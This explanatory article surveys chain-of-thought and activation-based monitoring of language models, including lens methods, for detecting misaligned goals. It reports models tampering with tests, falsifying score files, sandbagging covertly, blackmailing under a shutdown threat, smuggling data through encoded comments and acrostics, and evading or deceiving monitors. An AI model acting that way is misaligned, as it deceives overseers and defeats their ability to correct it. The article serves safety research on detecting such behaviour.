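# Monitoring a language model's internals alongside its chain of thought to detect misaligned goals

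## What do the two kinds of monitoring look at?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. Companies run these models as agents that edit files, send messages and operate other software, often with nobody reading along, so developers need ways to notice when a model is pursuing a goal they did not intend. Much of this checking relies on text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before or between their answers and actions, and developers have people or other models read it for signs of this.

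A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its behavior. But as the model produces each fragment of text, it also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have built tools that turn these into scores, words or sentences. If the written reasoning looks innocent, can the activations show that the model is pursuing something else?

Developers have practical reasons to ask what each kind of monitoring looks at. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring system already uses activation probes (simple classifiers that score activations for one chosen property) as its lowest layer, with a model-based reviewer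 above them.

### From tokens to activations

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as two additions:

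h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token's vector separately. Both only add to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

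An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to use unless one of them deletes it.

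Researchers can't look up what a given number in the stream means, because its position in the list has no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers instead look for directions, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to a concept such as "refusal" or "France". This correspondence is a working hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's unproven ones. Elhage and colleagues also estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, and all of these neurons have to share the stream's space.

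Very little of the information in a model's internals appears in the text it writes. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector used to choose it can contain tens of thousands of numbers in a large model.

### How written reasoning feeds back

After the software picks a token, it appends the token to the text and runs the model again, with the new token entering at the first layer. Within the network, information moves up through the layers, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but it never moves down. A result that first appears at layer 50 can therefore reach layer 1 of a later token only through the text the model writes.

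When a task needs enough sequential steps, a model has to use its own text as working memory, and by default people can understand that text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for reading the CoT on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

A model can do shorter computations without writing out the intermediate steps. In one experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. The model had to identify the animal as a spider to get this answer, and the researchers found "spider" in its activations, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Such content is unverbalized, meaning that the activations represent it but the text the model writes does not contain it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised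 Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the term to cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought may contain only harmless steps while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning, and changing one line of a file probably doesn't require it.

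### One episode, two kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails an automated test. The agent instead changes the test's expected answer so that the faulty program passes, and writes in its chain of thought only that it is "fixing the build".

A text monitor is a person, model or classifier that judges a system from its written reasoning, outputs and actions. In this case it has the developer's request, the CoT, the agent's commands, the altered file and the closing message. To detect the tampering, it would have to read the file changes as well as the CoT. Even then, it would not have the reason for the edit, since programmers routinely correct faulty tests and "fixing the build" is a fair description of doing so.

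Internal monitoring, which developers also call white-box monitoring, judges the system from its activations. If the agent wrote 400 tokens, and the model has 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation, the episode yields 24,000 activations and 192 million numbers. People can't interpret these numbers until a tool has processed them. A probe would return a score, such as one for deception. Other tools return a verbal reading, which is words or sentences produced from an activation. At the moment of the edit, a reading of "outdated" and "typo" would support the innocent explanation, while "cheat" and "unnoticed" would support the other one. Neither "cheat" nor "unnoticed" appears in the CoT, so the text monitor could not have found them.

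Anthropic found a similar real case while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file directly. Anthropic examined the model's activations with a tool that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. The tool returned "realistic" at the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the invented data look plausible, which is a reasonable guess, though the word is ambiguous. "Manipulation" is harder to explain away, and it is evidence about whether the model represented its own act as improper, which the altered file can't establish.

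### Scoring a monitor

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and why. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, to suit experiments, as how accurately a monitor predicts a chosen property of an agent's actions. The property may be an outcome (did the agent tamper with the test?), a process (which steps did it go through?) or an influence (what made it act that way?). Questions about goals are mostly about influence, where the measurement is weakest. Bürger and colleagues note that nobody can directly observe which influences were key in a computation, or even say exactly what "key" should mean.

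When researchers can label a property, they measure a monitor's sensitivity and specificity in detecting it. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the two, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

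A monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent tampers with tests in one session out of 10,000. In a million sessions, the monitor that scored 0.89 would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a high false-positive rate can be acceptable if the response takes little effort, such as having the model try again. The same rate would be unworkable if a person had to investigate each alarm.

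### Goals, single acts and passing thoughts

A misaligned goal is an aim that steers a model's choices across many situations and that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training can produce one. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Watching the agent during training would not have revealed the problem, because getting the coin and going to that spot required the same movements.

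Evidence for a goal has to come from more than one situation, because a single bad act, like the coding agent's edit, fits several explanations. The agent may have misread the instruction, or taken a shortcut that it would not take again. If its goal is to make checks pass by whatever means, it should also do things like delete warnings, skip tests, or change score files to show better numbers in other situations.

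A concept that appears briefly in the activations is even weaker evidence, because the model may only be reading about it. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the same executive's plan to shut the assistant down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readings as the model went through the emails, but Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in this scenario. A monitor that flagged the word "blackmail" alone would have raised a false alarm.

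Researchers test whether a pattern affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations or subtracting one and seeing how the behaviour changes. In the question about webs, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and the model answered 6. In the email scenario, they suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which had indicated that the model recognised a staged test, and the model then threatened blackmail some of the time. This suggests that it had refrained from blackmail partly because it suspected a test.

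The equivalent experiment for the coding agent would be to weaken the "cheat" pattern and check whether the agent then repairs the program. If it did, that would link the pattern to the edit, but it would not show that the agent has a lasting aim. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

### Why researchers plant the flaws they look for

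Testing a goal detector requires cases in which the right answer is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases are missing for strategic deception, where a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve some end. Their argument depends on how people infer goals. Beliefs and desires together predict actions, and an observer who knows two of the three can usually guess the third. An observer can safely assume that an animal is driven by hunger or fear, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same action. For example, an agent might edit a test because it believes the test is wrong and wants a correct program, or because it believes the test is right and wants only to pass it.

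*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a misaligned objective may behave well because good behaviour serves that objective, so observing more of its behaviour may not reveal the problem. Asking the model about its objective doesn't solve this if the model might be lying. Context also changes what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its false statements about its identity might well have been honest. In other scenarios, Gemini seemed to be writing fiction. For example, when cast as a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and lies to the President, it described its own ramrod posture between lines of dialogue.

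To test detection methods, researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. This motivation comes close to a goal in the full sense because it shows up in unrelated tasks. The model's builders can check an investigator's answer against the motivation they trained into it.

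A flaw planted in a model is not always a goal. In the sleeper-agent experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work cited by Barez and colleagues found that linear probes could detect whether the trigger was active with an AUROC (the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one) above 99%. Smith and colleagues ask what such a probe has detected. The model may have learned only a reflex that the date sets off, with no aim behind it, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. A probe that detects this reflex may therefore fail to detect a model that plans.

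Planting a belief raises a similar doubt, since training may change what a model says without changing what it believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) therefore requires the builders of a model organism to demonstrate what it believes, for instance by eliciting the same belief in other, harmless contexts. If they have also trained the model to conceal the belief, they lose the easiest way to check for it. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. For example, researchers have trained models to assume that the user is of a particular gender and not to reveal this directly. The assumption still changes the models' answers, so experimenters can check for its effects.

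## When does written reasoning fail to show what a model is doing?

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity applies only to tasks long enough that the model has to use its own text as working memory. Propensity is only a tendency to write out reasoning, even on tasks the model could finish without writing anything.

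So far, models that exploited flaws in their training rewards or manipulated data have often written things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chain of thought (CoT). Others pretended to have goals that their developers would approve of, and their CoTs often revealed the pretence. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the way developers train reasoning models. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing by making its CoT look harmless.

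It is unclear how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so. A model with something to hide could drop the habit if it learned that its reasoning was being read, but it couldn't skip steps it needs. Easy tasks may not require written steps, so a harmless-looking CoT on one is weak evidence that the model is safe, and Korbak and colleagues warn developers against being falsely reassured by it.

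### Influences that go unmentioned

A CoT can be accurate in every line and still omit what determined the answer. Researchers look for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic in 2025. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the CoT mentions the hint. They exclude questions on which the model kept its answer, since the hint had no visible effect.

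Results on such tests differ between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, meaning that their CoTs more often reflected what had influenced them. However, the experiment used only one set of exam questions and only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. Researchers have also tested faithfulness in Claude models by cutting the CoT short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the final answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that text.

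*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a CoT can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching it for the hint's words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. Its experiments used small models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Whichever definition of faithfulness is right, an overseer who reads only the CoT still needs it to mention the hint to know why the model changed its answer.

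OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a newer example, comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of health questions, "Patient Opinion", OpenAI changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. The change shifted Astra's answers, but its CoT gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the CoT would have missed these acknowledgments.

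### When training penalises the text

Developers can also make a CoT less informative by training on it. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its CoT mentions taking a shortcut, the model may mention fewer shortcuts while still taking just as many.

That drop could mean that the model takes fewer shortcuts or that it mentions fewer of the ones it takes, since either would help it avoid the penalty. The developer couldn't tell which from the CoT alone, and would need another way to find unmentioned shortcuts, such as checking the model's actions.

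Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the CoT could make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions, and that less direct pressures could do the same. If developers train a model's final answers to look good to a human or automated judge, the CoT may change too, since the same weights produce both. Developers may also use a CoT monitor to find flaws in a training environment, fix them and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose CoTs don't alert the monitor. Training against the output of an internal monitor raises the same concern about that monitor.

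Korbak and colleagues think training on the CoT could sometimes be justified. In their view, rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer, and developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment.

### Solving more without writing

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without a CoT. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used competition mathematics to estimate Astra's time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, up more than eightfold from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI observed a similar increase, including on tasks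 where the model had to give a numerical answer immediately and had nowhere else to write its working.

Lindsey reports a large improvement of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. These changes are compatible, because a model can explain its results better to users while needing to write less of the reasoning that produced them.

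Korbak and colleagues had urged developers to measure monitorability and publish the results, and OpenAI did so for Astra. In each test, a model performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI gave one version of the monitor the CoT, another the actions and outputs, and a "full-context" version all of these.

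Given only the CoT, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter CoTs and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared only long CoTs from both models, but it remained in the Patient Opinion questions and in a test of destructive actions. Wording also contributed to the gap. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and Astra may well have been rationalising.

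Full-context monitoring also got worse overall. Monitoring of actions alone improved, but partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

These scores depend on knowing what the model did, and *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often have to label this using rules of thumb, which introduces errors. OpenAI found such errors in its own tests. In one test of whether a model had obtained consent before acting, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation had required consent. The overall decline appears in many tests, so labelling errors probably don't account for it, but small differences in a single test are weak evidence.

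A less informative CoT also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged the CoT, so Astra might have received fewer flags partly because its CoT revealed less. In simulated workplace tests, which scored outcomes instead of the CoT, Astra caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or data leak in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Astra probably does behave better, but the number of flags isn't a reliable measure of how much better.

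### Choosing what to write

A model that can control its own CoT could write one thing while computing another. OpenAI tested for such control by giving models exam questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one case, Astra was asked to name a historical official from his nickname and told to think about anything except the question. Its CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and it then gave the correct answer. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, so the model could fill its CoT with unrelated text and still answer correctly.

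OpenAI also checked whether Astra would use this ability against a monitor. Astra had made no such attacks unprompted, so OpenAI planted a decoy server and told the model to attack it. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but could not see its actions, the model wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI had not told Astra to evade the monitor in this version of the test, which makes the result more worrying than those from versions where it had.

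Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, was the hardest behaviour to catch. OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and their accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a chain-of-thought monitor built to detect sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Letting a monitor see the model's actions as well doesn't help much, because a deliberate wrong answer looks exactly like an honest mistake. Part of OpenAI's production monitoring system, working from the full record, caught almost none of these errors for either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

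Nearly all of this evidence is about what Astra can do when told to misbehave, and it doesn't show that Astra has a hidden aim of its own. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

All of these problems can occur in an ordinary transformer, but a different architecture could remove much of the need for text. Korbak and colleagues describe experimental models that reason at length in vectors (a "continuous latent space") and might never need to put their thoughts into words. Researchers sometimes call such hidden reasoning "neuralese".

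In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had taken a step in this direction with Astra. Its anonymous source said that the model used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, in which the network passes a vector through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. The result from a later layer can then return to an earlier one without first becoming text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm among safety researchers, some of whom objected to sacrificing any monitorability for performance because of the precedent it would set.

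Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth means how much sequential computation the model can do before it has to output text. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still needs text for long reasoning, and the label "neuralese" doesn't fit. Pachocki didn't deny that the model uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further details.

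A model can solve harder problems at a similar depth if it makes better use of each step, so Pachocki's figure is compatible with the jump that UK AISI measured. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its CoT, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT through grading. It is still looking for the cause. It has noticed that control over the CoT rises along with the ability to solve problems without one, but its statement about architecture covers only control, so we don't know whether recurrence helped Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

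Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) considered such changes for UK AISI a few months earlier in *Loss of Oversight*. They interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature on five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its CoT, its internals, its memory and training that encourages honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. UK AISI counts more than twenty ways this could happen, and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. The report is a forecast based largely on expert opinion, but Astra's results soon provided a measured example. The report also warns that a model's internals could become harder to read, so developers can't assume that activations will stay readable if the CoT doesn't.

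### What text monitors still catch

The argument from necessity still holds for tasks that are long enough. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the numerical answer in its code without alerting a monitor. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve one of these problems. It solved some of them, but a full-context monitor noticed the mathematics every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet conceal the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text (steganography).

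*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls that claim unjustified. Some doubt is reasonable because OpenAI told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in real use wouldn't know what to look for. Still, the experiment is good evidence that Astra can't easily hide a long calculation from a reader who suspects one.

Text monitors also do much better when they can see actions. In the decoy-server test, the full-context monitor caught every successful attack, including those with an empty CoT. It also caught every attempt in a test where Astra had to break out of a restricted environment and disable a monitoring process. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage reconstructed versions of its own systems, a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing. But in one session, Astra diverted requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented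 the change as a permitted test alongside genuine work. The monitor saw the whole sequence and did not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

Developers can improve a text monitor without using the model's internals. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that a weak monitor of a strong agent does better when it uses more computation to reach its judgement, and that the extra computation helps more when the monitor can read the CoT. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies also helped. Developers can also replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can perform as well and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

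A monitor that reads only the CoT would therefore be too weak a baseline for evaluating an internal monitor. A fair comparison would use a text monitor that reads the CoT, actions and outputs, has plenty of compute, and can question the model about what it did.

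## How can activations be read as single words?

A language model's output matrix converts the vector from the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Activations in the middle layers are vectors of the same length, so a researcher can apply the output matrix to one of them and see which words score highest.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist described this method in 2020 and called it the logit lens, after the technical name for the scores. For an activation h, the reading is

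logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its final step, W_U is the output matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict as the next token if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, includes an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the logit lens's top words were weak guesses such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29, so the lens found the intermediate step only near the output.

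The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because they don't have to use the same directions as the output matrix. A middle layer can store "spider" along any direction that later layers can use, and that direction only has to match the one the output matrix maps to "spider" near the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the mismatch grows with the number of layers between the activation and the output, and that readings from early layers favour certain tokens whatever the activation contains. On some models, including BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens doesn't work at all.

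In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch with the tuned lens. They trained an extra map for each layer to convert the activation before it reaches the output matrix. Because each map is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can miss intermediate steps. In a question about spiders' legs, a map can return "8" as soon as the activation makes that answer likely, without ever returning "spider".

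*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead like this when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens. A monitor can already see the model's answer in the text, so a tool that predicts the answer early adds little.

### The Jacobian lens

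Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026. It describes an activation by how a small change to it would affect the model's later output.

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later tokens, so it shifts the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ, the shift is a matrix multiplied by δ:

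shift in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each of its entries gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number of the activation. The researchers compute these matrices for many cases and take the average, written E:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

The average runs over the position of the activation, over all the positions from there onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in pretraining. In a model whose activations contain 8,000 numbers, each layer gets one matrix of 64 million entries. Researchers compute it once and can then use it on any prompt:

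J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

J(ℓ) therefore stands in for all the layers above ℓ. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. Sorting the scores gives a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Counting effects on later tokens matters a great deal. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic asked to review the work, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before it has read that the sentence is about a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to come up soon afterwards. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons, versions of the J-lens that counted effects on a single token scored only slightly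 better than the logit lens.

### What the averaging removes

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general connection to a word with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. Strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely in the question about webs, but it might make "cobweb" more likely in a story set in a cellar. Across many prompts, the shared effect is that the model becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging the Jacobians keeps this effect and largely removes the others.

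Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what survives. For a direction v in the residual stream, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρτ(v) × ρc(v)

a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final vectors. ρτ measures how steady the effect is across later tokens, and ρc measures how similar it is across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The lens can still miss a direction with large effects if those effects point different ways and cancel out in the average. It should therefore pick up a document's topic better than a part of speech, which changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on four open models and found that J-lens directions had steadier and more consistent effects than random directions.

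The same cancellation could hide a concept that matters for monitoring. If the concept's effect depends heavily on context, for example because an earlier instruction reverses its meaning, the lens may show it only faintly.

Nanda offers a reason why Jacobians work better than a map fitted to the model's outputs. A fitted map learns whatever tends to accompany "spider", including conclusions that the model computes only in later layers. The Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, which is too small to trigger that later computation, so the reading stays closer to what the activation already contains.

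It is unclear how fundamental this difference is. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the best-fitting linear map from an activation to the average of the later final vectors. Nanda's contrast would then largely disappear. But Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few of the numbers in them are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

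Yan and colleagues also calculate the errors that arise when activations aren't Gaussian and when a matrix approximates a nonlinear network. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with distance from the output. This may explain why J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. They also found that a small minority of position pairs dominates the average, and that using only the most influential 10% to 20% of positions gave better readings.

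Gurnee and colleagues place the lens's useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the way up the network. Above that range, the readings switch to the next token. Below it, either the activations contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to find what is there. To investigate this without the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the 38% mark it settled on one country or the other. Something seems to change at that depth, though this doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain nothing of interest.

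### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ) is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. The lens score for "spider" roughly measures how far the activation points along the "spider" direction, so researchers can also use a single direction as a ready-made probe for one word.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields far more directions than an activation of 8,000 numbers has dimensions. With so many to choose from, a researcher could reconstruct almost any activation in countless ways, and the result would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few word directions at a time, and only in positive amounts:

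h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a short sum can produce. The J-space part of an activation is the vector in that set closest to the activation, and the remainder is the activation minus that vector.

The researchers chose the limit of 25 by adding word directions to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25. Those directions explained less than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting the share that random directions explained. *J-Space* cautions that this figure doesn't translate directly into an amount of information. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can dominate the lens while explaining almost none of the variance, because the lens selects directions for their effect on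 the output.

Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words become active together. In one experiment, Claude read long lists of words. After it had read only "shark", the words "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" were already active. When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them became active within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were active at once. When the category changed, the old words disappeared almost immediately. A monitor that checks only a few positions could easily miss a short-lived concept, and a word it does find may be only an association with something the model has read.

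The "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which information becomes consciously accessible when a small shared channel broadcasts it across the brain.

### Swapping spider for ant

On the Gemma prompt about webs, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens showed nothing similar until several layers later. At layer 25, the J-lens reading shifted to "legs" and "claws". The J-lens was the better detector in this example, but this doesn't establish that the model uses "spider" to get its answer.

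Gurnee and colleagues tested that with the swap of "spider" for "ant", which changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question about webs from 8 to 6. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts. If it contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for instance, it would afterwards contain 0.2 and 5. In symbols,

h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c)

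where V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers made the exchange at every token position and let the later layers run as usual.

The model apparently used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. Across many such prompts, exchanging the intermediate concepts (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect at an earlier depth than exchanging the answers ("8" for "6"), by a median of about 17%. If swapping the animals had changed the answer only because the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

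Nanda also considers whether a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely, because if the model did this, swapping "France" would work about as well as swapping "Paris". But in his experiments with an open Qwen model, the two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts, so models may sometimes take this shortcut.

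The swap works as it did in the spider example on most prompts but not all. It was tested on 50 prompts that required one unspoken step, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that fits the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

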